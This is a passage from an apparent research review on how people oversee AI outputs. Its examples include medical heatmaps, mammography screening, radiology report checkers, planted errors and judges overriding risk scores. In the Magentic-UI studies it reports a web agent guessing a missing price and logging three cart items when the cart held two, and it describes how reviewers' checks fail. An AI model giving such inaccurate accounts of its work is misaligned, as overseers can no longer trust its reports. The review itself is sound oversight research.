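The figures are changes from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0%. Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the accuracy lost because of the biased model, and the plausible range for their effect is from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

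Heatmaps sometimes made a model's flaw visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, although the highlighted areas lay outside the lungs. To benefit from the heatmap, they had to understand what the colours meant, conclude that the model was unreliable, and then make the diagnosis themselves. Two thirds of the participants didn't know that AI could be biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

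Heatmaps worked much better for the six breast radiologists in Milan. With heatmaps, they followed wrong advice in 17.8% of altered cases and abandoned a correct answer for it in 17.2%, both roughly half the rates without heatmaps, according to AuntMinnieEurope. The heatmaps made errors less persuasive in this study, though Pesapane warned that a confident algorithm can have the opposite effect.

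The Milan radiologists specialise in breast images, so they could judge for themselves whether a highlighted area was suspicious. That makes the heatmap closer to the route through the maze. But the result may overstate how much heatmaps help. The radiologists used them in the last of three sessions with the same mammograms, so practice may have helped. The team also created the errors by altering the AI's recommendations. If it didn't alter the heatmaps to match, they could have conflicted with the false advice in a way that a real model's heatmaps would not.

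Heatmaps added little for another group of specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The additional gain from heatmaps could be due to chance.

### Reading an AI agent's log

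An agent that browses the web leaves a log of its steps, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use such logs, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser.

In the first study, participants used the standard log while running several tasks at once. Together, they and the agent got the wrong result in 16 of 31 completed attempts at the three set tasks. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and guessed it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer. Many participants found the log long and repetitive.

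The second study tried three shorter displays on finished tasks, some of which had wrong answers:

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 7 min 7 s |
| Short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 4 min 54 s |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 9 min 2 s |

Like the developers who check only an agent's plan, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this by drawing attention to the plan. The list showed what had to be true for the answer to be right and which choices the agent had made for the user. However, each display was used with different tasks, so differences between the displays may partly reflect how hard the tasks were.

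For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full log and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one, with a target of five minutes each. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the standard one. When they correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the standard one.

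The new display doesn't seem to have helped participants catch more errors, though. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, and that the small gain in accuracy came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. When they missed an error, their confidence in their judgement was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old.

The display's green check marks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers prepared the list by hand from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as complete also appeared as complete on the display. A check mark looks like independent verification even when it only repeats the agent's claim. The study had only 12 participants, so the effect on confidence is uncertain.

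### Showing changes and consequences

When an AI revises something, showing the reviewer what changed can make checking much less work. If an agent alters five lines of a 500-line program, the reviewer can start with those five. Three participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study asked for a clearer view of what had changed when the agent revised its plan.

Comparison can also reveal small but important edits in other documents. One AI summary in the chart review study described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when it should have been "moderate". The changed word would stand out next to an earlier note, although the doctor would still need to check whether the patient's condition had actually worsened. Comparison can't reveal a change that the AI should have made but didn't.

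Before approving an action, the reviewer needs to know what it will do, but permission prompts often show only a command. Before an agent runs `git reset --hard`, for example, the prompt could show that the command will discard changes to six files and that the developer can't undo this. If the software had saved a copy first, the prompt could show that, and a quicker check would be reasonable because a mistake would do less harm.

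The reviewer should see information taken directly from the files or website the agent is working on, not the agent's description of them. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The log listed three items in the shopping cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

### When more information means fewer catches

Each item added to a display takes time to read. Suppose a reviewer has 60 seconds and the display contains ten items, one of which reveals the error. If each item takes 10 seconds to read and the reviewer reads them in random order, they have a 60% chance of reaching the one that reveals the error. With twenty items, the chance falls to 30%. The designer can solve this by putting the important item first, but only if they know which one it is.

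The requirements list in the second Magentic-UI study had the highest catch rate, but people using it spent an average of nine minutes on each wrong answer. A reviewer with five minutes would have had to stop early or skip some of the evidence.

Extra text can also lead people to catch fewer errors when they have no deadline. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened a source for 22.1% of the wrong answers when they had an explanation and sources, compared with 27.9% when they had only sources. This difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the fall in the catch rate. A satisfying explanation may give people less reason to look further. A participant in Warren and colleagues' interviews said she would probably not check a source if she was in a rush.

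A shorter display can leave out the step that went wrong. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted an overview with the details one click away. That helps only if the reviewer has time to click and can act on what they find. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* that source links can't make up for a lack of time, knowledge or authority. If a nurse follows a link and finds that a discharge summary is wrong, this won't protect the patient unless the nurse can correct the summary or get someone else to correct it.

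## Which designs help people catch more errors?

Showing reviewers good evidence helps only if they look at it and are willing to disagree with the AI. Other designs control when reviewers see the AI's answer, which outputs they review, how long they have and what else checks the output. In Germany's breast screening programme, radiologists found 204 cancers after software prompted them to look again. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer helped online workers and trainee teachers, but not doctors classifying heart sounds.

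### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing designs are meant to keep people from quickly accepting an answer, so that they think about the case themselves. In the best-known version, the reviewer records an answer before seeing the AI's and can then revise their own. This should reduce anchoring, because the reviewer already has an opinion to compare with the AI's.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three cognitive forcing designs with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements but chose the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The cognitive forcing designs made participants answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click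 a button to see it.

| | Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient removed across all meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Immediate suggestion | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on the same meals. It made no clear difference to the overall share of right answers. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with forcing. On these rough figures, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. It can be worthwhile at lower error rates if missing an error does more harm than overriding a correct answer.

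The three versions worked about equally well. But people tended to like and trust a design less when it helped them resist wrong suggestions, so reviewers may switch such a design off if they can.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) found no benefit from having people answer before they see the AI's answer. In the trial, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but made it less accurate as the experiment went on. It was right about 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50%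 of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Because there were only two possible answers, participants' accuracy on the last ten sounds was also the share of the AI's errors they caught. Those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65%, and those who judged first caught 52%. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that judging first helped.

The second group's initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so participants must have abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's, as the radiologists in Milan did. Participants' confidence in their own judgement also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable.

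For the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. This may have confused participants instead of warning them.

In Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers resisted misleading AI advice better when they made their own judgment before seeing it. They read classroom scenarios and chose both a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. On those, the odds of a correct answer were 1.91 times as high for trainees who had judged first, which would raise a success rate of 40% to 56%. When the advice was good, trainees who had judged first did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance.

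This may be because the trainees could go back to the scenario and check which reason fitted it, whereas a doctor who is unsure about a heart murmur can only listen again. But written cases don't guarantee success. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed.

Another design shows the AI's answer only when it contradicts the person's. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this on a task with two possible answers. When the AI was wrong, people had initially disagreed with it in 74% of cases and kept their correct answer in 84% of those, so they ended up right about 62% of the time. In the other 26% of cases, the person had made the same mistake as the AI, so the AI's answer did not appear. Overall accuracy was no better than when people always saw the AI's answer.

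The AI's answer must also be independent of the person's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of AI as a second opinion for clinicians, the AI seemed to lean towards the clinician's first answer, despite instructions to study the case independently. A safer design would have the AI complete its analysis before it receives the clinician's answer.

### A prompt for a second look

The German screening programme used a similar approach on a much larger scale. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and if either finds something suspicious, a group of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. At least one radiologist used AI software for 260,739 of them.

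With the software's "safety net", a radiologist first judged the mammogram without seeing any areas the AI had marked as suspicious. If the radiologist called it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed the marked area and prompted them to reconsider. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 prompts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 prompts shown.

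Here the software checks the person's work, but a hospital could use the same method to check AI-drafted reports. A separate system would examine the scan and alert the radiologist if it found something the draft left out.

Mammograms that triggered the safety net's prompt took longer to read. Their median reading time was 99 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for mammograms the AI had left unclassified and 16 seconds for those it had tagged as normal. If each prompt added about 70 seconds, all 2,233 would have added 43 hours, or 13 minutes per cancer.

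After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women. But they chose when to use the software, so the groups may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. The second radiologist might also have found some of the 204 cancers anyway. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

### AI that checks the text

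Language models can also look for errors in a finished report. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this on 95,582 reports from a Chinese hospital. Junior radiologists had drafted the reports and senior colleagues had reviewed them, yet 4.6% still contained an error visible in the text, such as naming the left side in one section and the right in another. The model Qwen3 flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of its flags were correct.

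The researchers then gave the model and three radiologists 300 faulty reports. The model found and correctly classified 96% of the errors in an average of 5.8 seconds per report. The radiologists managed 45% to 67% and took about a minute per report.

But neither the model nor the radiologists saw the scans. An AI draft that never mentions a haemorrhage can still be consistent, so this kind of check can't find the most dangerous omissions. It can catch a wrong side or a contradiction, which may leave the radiologist more time to study the images.

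Results vary with the model and its instructions. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model DeepSeek-R1 found 61% of planted errors without examples and 84% with six example reports added to its instructions. Radiologists in training found 52% to 53%. On 800 real reports, the model flagged 117 real errors and raised about 90 false alarms, so 56.5% of its flags were correct.

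False alarms become a bigger problem as errors become rarer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RadCoT*, consider a checker that catches 75% of faulty reports and wrongly flags 9% of correct ones. For every 1,000 reports, it would produce:

| Reports with errors | Faulty reports flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 88 | 15% |
| 5% | 38 | 86 | 30% |
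| 10% | 75 | 81 | 48% |
| 20% | 150 | 72 | 68% |

When 2% of reports contain errors, the reviewer gets almost six false alarms for every real error and may start to dismiss all alarms. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that verifies its own findings before it reports them. This verification raised the share of correct flags from 6.3% to 15.9%, so most flags were still wrong.

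A check can also indicate how far the reviewer should trust an answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three other language models rated ChatGPT's advice, and physicians saw the average rating as a number and a traffic-light color. They also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. These cues improved physicians' scores, but the true gain could be as small as 1.4 percentage points, and the trial doesn't show which cue helped. Other models may also be worse at spotting mistakes a language model makes on its own than mistakes researchers insert.

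Two checks work best together if they miss different errors. If their misses are independent, the combined catch rate is:

combined catch rate = 1 − (1 − person's catch rate) × (1 − software's catch rate)

A person who catches 50% of errors and software that catches 80% would together catch 90% if the person caught half of the errors that the software missed. If the person caught only 10% of those, the total would be 82%. The tests of Claude Code's automated check showed this kind of overlap, because people were less likely to refuse the dangerous commands that the check had missed.

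### Sending only some outputs to a person

If most outputs are correct, reviewers can save time by checking only those that seem uncertain or could do serious harm. They may also catch a larger share of the errors in the outputs they check, because people notice errors more easily when errors are more common.

The German study shows how much time this could save. In the group screened with AI, the software tagged 154,891 mammograms (59%) as normal. Radiologists still read them and found 20 cancers, or one for every 7,700 mammograms. At an average of 39 seconds per mammogram, one radiologist would have to read for about 84 hours to find one of these cancers. The radiologists also recalled 1,905 of the women whose mammograms were tagged as normal, and almost all of them did not have cancer.

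Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. The cancer detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, close to the actual 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. This strongly supports selective review in this programme. But the calculation leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, and nobody has tested the scenario in a trial with real patients.

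The main danger is a confident error, which never reaches a reviewer:

share of all errors stopped = share of errors sent for review × catch rate

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with confidence scores, a reviewer who checked the least confident tenth saw 69% of the errors if the scores were accurate and 31% if the AI was overconfident. If the reviewer caught 75% of the errors they saw, they would stop 52% of all errors in the first case and 23% in the second.

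Reviewers can look for confident errors by checking a random sample of the other outputs. This works well if the AI malfunctions, but not for very rare errors. A 1% sample of the German mammograms tagged as normal would contain about 1,550 images and an average of only 0.2 cancers that radiologists found. If a faulty update caused the AI to miss cancer in 1% of these women, the same sample would contain about 15 missed cancers.

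A system can select outputs for human review based on the harm they could do, rather than on the AI's confidence. A hospital could require a full review of every head CT after an injury, and a software company could require approval for any command that affects customers' data. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting such limits on AI agents in advance. But someone has to anticipate which actions are dangerous, and a harmless-looking command can run a destructive program.

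### Planting errors

Airports use planted threats to keep security officers alert and measure how well they search. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how this works:

1. Software adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. It does this for about 1–4% of bags.
2. An officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
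3. The software immediately shows whether it planted the item. If it did, the officer checks the bag again without it. If not, staff inspect the bag.
4. The software records whether the officer found the planted item. In the European Union, officers who miss too many must have extra training.

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 officers over four years. Officers' results on the planted threats predicted how well they did when undercover testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them, so these results are a useful measure of how well officers find real threats.

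Scoring an officer with a reliability of 0.7 takes about 100 planted threats. At that level, 70% of the variation between officers' scores reflects real differences. If the results have consequences for individuals, the researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9. By their formula, 0.8 takes about 170 planted threats and 0.9 takes about 390. A radiologist who checks 50 AI drafts a day, with errors planted in 2% of them, would need 100 working days to see 100 planted errors.

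The study didn't compare officers with and without planted threats, so it can't show whether planting them helps officers catch more. Signal detection theory suggests that it could. In the earlier example, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who weighed missed errors and false overrides equally caught only 5% of errors when 0.5% of outputs were wrong. If planted errors raised that share to 3%, the reviewer's best strategy would catch 23% of errors, but it would also wrongly override about three more of every 1,000 correct outputs.

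Planting errors works only if reviewers can't tell them from real ones. In an earlier study, baggage screening officers thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that officers may learn to spot the editing instead of the weapon, which could undermine the method.

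A planted error must also never take effect. A hospital would have to restore the correct draft if the radiologist missed the error, and a carmaker can't plant a dangerous steering command on a real motorway. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in AI agents' work and giving reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. They warn that employers could misuse the results for surveillance or performance reviews.

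### Delays, holds and undo

A hold delays an approved output for a set time, and an undo reverses it after it takes effect. Both give people more time to catch errors. Some email programs, for example, wait up to 30 seconds after the user presses "send". A coding agent could save a copy of a developer's files before it runs `git reset --hard`, so the developer could restore them hours later.

Undo has an advantage over approval because people can respond to what happened. A developer who didn't understand a command will probably notice that it deleted their morning's work. But nobody can undo a missile strike or reliably retrieve a leaked password.

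A hold gives people time to check an output, but making it longer won't catch more errors if nobody looks at the output again. A hold is more useful if someone else reviews the output in the meantime, or if new information, such as a laboratory result, may arrive.

Holds also delay correct outputs. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs a day, a ten-minute hold would keep about seven outputs waiting at any time. A delay hardly matters for marketing emails but could be disastrous for emergency braking, as Uber's one-second pause in Tempe showed.

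Buçinca and colleagues tested a different kind of delay, in which participants waited 30 seconds before seeing the AI's answer. It worked about as well as their other forcing designs, perhaps because people used the wait to form their own opinion. This result doesn't show how many errors people would catch if an output were held after they approved it.

### Rotation, workload and training

European rules limit airport security officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, after which they must take a break or do another task. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) tested whether this limit is necessary. In a one-hour laboratory task, officers who took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes performed no better than those who worked straight through.

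In a four-month study at a European airport, security officers inspected images for up to 60 minutes at a time. The share of planted threats they found fell during a session only when they had to inspect many images per minute. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. For people who review AI outputs, limiting how many they review per hour may matter as much as regular breaks, but it requires more reviewers.

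Teaching people about AI's weaknesses is cheaper but may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who had completed a 20-hour course still did worse when the AI's advice contained errors. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which prompting clinicians at the moment of decision worked better than teaching them about bias beforehand.

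Practice at the task itself may be more useful. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI to keep the skill they need to recognise its errors. Schlicker and colleagues point out that judging a case before seeing the AI's output could also preserve this skill, even where it doesn't improve the decision at hand. Neither paper tested whether these practices preserve the skill.

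### Loosening review in stages

An organisation can also start with full review and relax it as evidence about the AI accumulates. Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe acne treatments, but only from a short list of products applied to the skin. Human review could then have three stages:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them.
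3. After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

In the first stage, a physician approves prescriptions in advance. From the second stage on, a physician can still correct a prescription, but the patient may already have started the treatment. The short list of products limits the harm that a delayed correction can allow.

A hundred prescriptions are too few to reveal rare errors. If physicians find no errors in them, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they find none in 500, the limit falls to 0.6%. These limits assume that physicians catch every error. If they catch only half, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%.

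A major software update can also change the AI's error rate, so it would be sensible to return to the first stage after one.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | How it could help | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | People form an opinion before the AI can influence it | Online workers were right 27% of the time instead of 8% when the AI was wrong, but doctors judging heart sounds did not benefit | People may still abandon correct answers |
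| Prompt for a second look | Software asks people to reconsider when it disagrees | 204 cancers found after 2,233 prompts in Germany | No prompt appears if both make the same mistake |
| Automated text check | A language model looks for mistakes and contradictions | A model found 96% of errors in faulty radiology reports; radiologists found 45–67% | It can't find errors that are visible only on the scan |
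| Selective review | People concentrate on uncertain or high-stakes outputs | In a simulation, German screening kept most of its gain with over half of the mammograms unread | Confident errors never reach a person |
| Planted errors | Errors become less rare, and employers can measure the catch rate | Airport officers' results predicted how they did in undercover tests | Planted errors may look different from real ones |
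| Holds and undo | People have longer to notice and reverse an error | Indirect: a 30-second wait before the AI's answer reduced reliance on wrong suggestions | Some harm is irreversible, and people may not use the extra time |
| Rotation and workload limits | People stay attentive | Airport officers' detection fell during a session only under a heavy workload | More reviewers are needed |
| Training | People learn what errors to expect | Physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse with faulty advice | Knowing about a bias may not prevent it |
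| Loosening in stages | Review matches the evidence about the AI's reliability | Only a calculation: 500 outputs without an error suggest an error rate below about 0.6% | Early stages may be too short to reveal rare errors |

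## When does an override make the result worse?

An override makes the result worse when the reviewer replaces a correct output with a wrong one, or a wrong output with a more harmful one. Correct outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones, so a reviewer who catches many errors can still do more harm than good by changing a small share of the correct outputs. In one American city, judges who overruled an algorithm's bail recommendations did worse on average than the algorithm would have done alone.

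### Weighing errors caught against correct outputs spoiled

On average, reviewing an output is worthwhile if:

error rate × catch rate × harm of an error > (1 − error rate) × false override rate × harm of a spoiled output + cost of review and delay

Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs. Of every 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong and the reviewer catches 20 of them. The other 950 are correct and the reviewer spoils 19. If a spoiled output does as much harm as an AI error, the net benefit is one fewer bad output. If each review takes a minute and a bad output takes ten hours to fix, the organisation spends almost 17 hours on review to save ten.

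Changing one number at a time can tip the balance either way:

| Change | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Net benefit, before the cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 19 | +1 |
| Error rate of 2% | 8 | 20 | −12 |
| Catch rate of 60% | 30 | 19 | +11 |
| False override rate of 5% | 20 | 48 | −28 |
| An error does 10 times as much harm as a spoiled output | 20 | 19 | +181 |

The unit in the last column is the harm of one spoiled output. If an uncorrected AI error is equally harmful, this reviewer's overrides prevent as much harm as they cause when the AI's error rate is 4.8%. Below that rate, they cause more harm than they prevent unless the reviewer becomes more reluctant to override.

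A needless override often does less harm than a missed error, but not always. A radiologist who deletes a real tumour from a correct draft report does as much harm as one who fails to add a tumour the draft missed.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's correction is right. A doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another has noticed the error, but the patient is no better off.

### Do people and AI do better together?

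*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone and the two did together. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small. These averages conceal large differences:

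| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People choose between set options | −0.27 |
| People create something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
| The AI is better alone | −0.54 |
| People are better alone | +0.46 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, because few experiments tested them, but the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks is statistically significant.

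In two tasks from one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time. People who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so per 1,000 reviews they spoiled about 40 more of the AI's answers than they fixed. People who identified birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so per 1,000 photographs they fixed about 170 more answers than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

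A researcher can see afterwards whether people or the AI did better, but an organisation can't always tell in advance. The experiments also date from January 2020 to June 2023. AI has since become much more capable, and if the pattern still holds, giving people the final say now lowers accuracy on more tasks than it did then.

People who are better than the AI don't always gain from working with it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested radiologists who read mammograms after a first reader and made the final decision. When the first reader was an AI with an accuracy of 74.0%, their overrides raised accuracy to 80.8%, still below the 84.5% that the radiologists who served as first readers had averaged on their own.

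A possible and more hopeful explanation of the overall result is that participants rarely got the feedback they needed to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the meta-analysis and found that only 10 of its 74 studies told participants the right answer after each case. The human–AI combination scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the human or the AI alone in experiments with feedback and 0.17 below it in those without, though neither figure clearly differs from zero.

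The contrast was larger in experiments where the AI explained its answers. Results were 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without it. None of the studies tested feedback directly, so other differences between them may explain the contrast. Feedback can be slow in real work, and a radiologist may not learn for two years that a scan showed an early cancer.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

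In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large city on the US east coast. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a released defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

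These overrides are hard to grade because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers worked around this in three steps:

1. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show how that whole group behaves.
2. From these cases, the researchers estimated how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested if the algorithm had made every decision.
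3. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Otherwise, a strict judge would look accurate simply for releasing fewer people.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

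The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, and less on demographic factors such as race, than the weaker judges did. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after handling a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

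In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, however, overrides improved decisions overall. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a judge's choices between cash bail and release without payment. The judge overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where it was shown. Following every recommendation would have produced worse decisions, mainly because that would have meant cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

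The Wisconsin trial covered only one judge, who may resemble the best 10% of judges in the other city. The studies' methods also differed. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as given. A judge can therefore be worse than an algorithm at ranking defendants by risk and still improve the algorithm's decisions if the cut-off is too strict.

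*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal justice, concludes that AI has so far had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. A fault set some of the tool's inputs to zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

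Staff often made up for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. These decisions seem to have been good. After investigating, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

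Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool flagged the riskiest reports for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline. They overrode 43% of the flags that the tool had raised by mistake, but also 34% of flags overall. Some of the overrides of correct flags may have been sensible, for example if someone had recently investigated the family.

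The staff may not have realised that any score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think they probably succeeded because they could hear the caller's account, could look up the family's records, which the fault had not affected, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. New staff who have always worked with the score might do worse. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study is weaker evidence of how staff would cope with a wildly inaccurate tool.

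In a later trial, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) gave teams of social workers access to a similar score for a random subset of 4,681 reported families. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

The teams used more than the score to decide which families to investigate. The algorithm predicted how much danger a child was in from the family's past records alone. The teams also knew about the new allegation and could consider whether another visit would help. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to estimate this because letting an algorithm decide by itself was neither legal nor practical.

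Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo's randomised study of 4,752 referrals, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, also found fewer later reports of maltreatment when supervisors saw a risk score. This shows that the score helped the supervisors, but not whether their overrides improved on it.

### Overrides in breast screening

The largest randomised trial comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for about 106,000 women. For half of the women, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

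| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that emerged between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

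Detection rose without more false alarms, even though fewer radiologists read some of the mammograms. This is good evidence that a second human reader isn't always necessary. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial had no AI-only group for comparison and can't show whether the radiologists' disagreements with the AI improved the results.

EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a German study of four commercial AI tools. None of them consistently made the five radiologists in the study more accurate, and some led to more false alarms.

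A British study measured both the benefits and the harms of overriding the AI. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took past mammograms from 45,602 women and replaced the second human reader with Google's AI. When a case needed arbitration, for example because the AI and the first reader disagreed, a pair of readers decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

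The AI or the first reader flagged 11.8% of the women without cancer for recall. Arbitration reduced this to 3.2%, sparing about 3,900 women a needless recall. But the arbitrators also rejected about 117 correct recalls, including 93 women whose cancer the AI had flagged. They avoided 33 needless recalls for every correct one they rejected, so leaving aside the resources arbitration takes, these overrides were worthwhile unless a chance to find a cancer sooner is worth more than avoiding 33 needless recalls.

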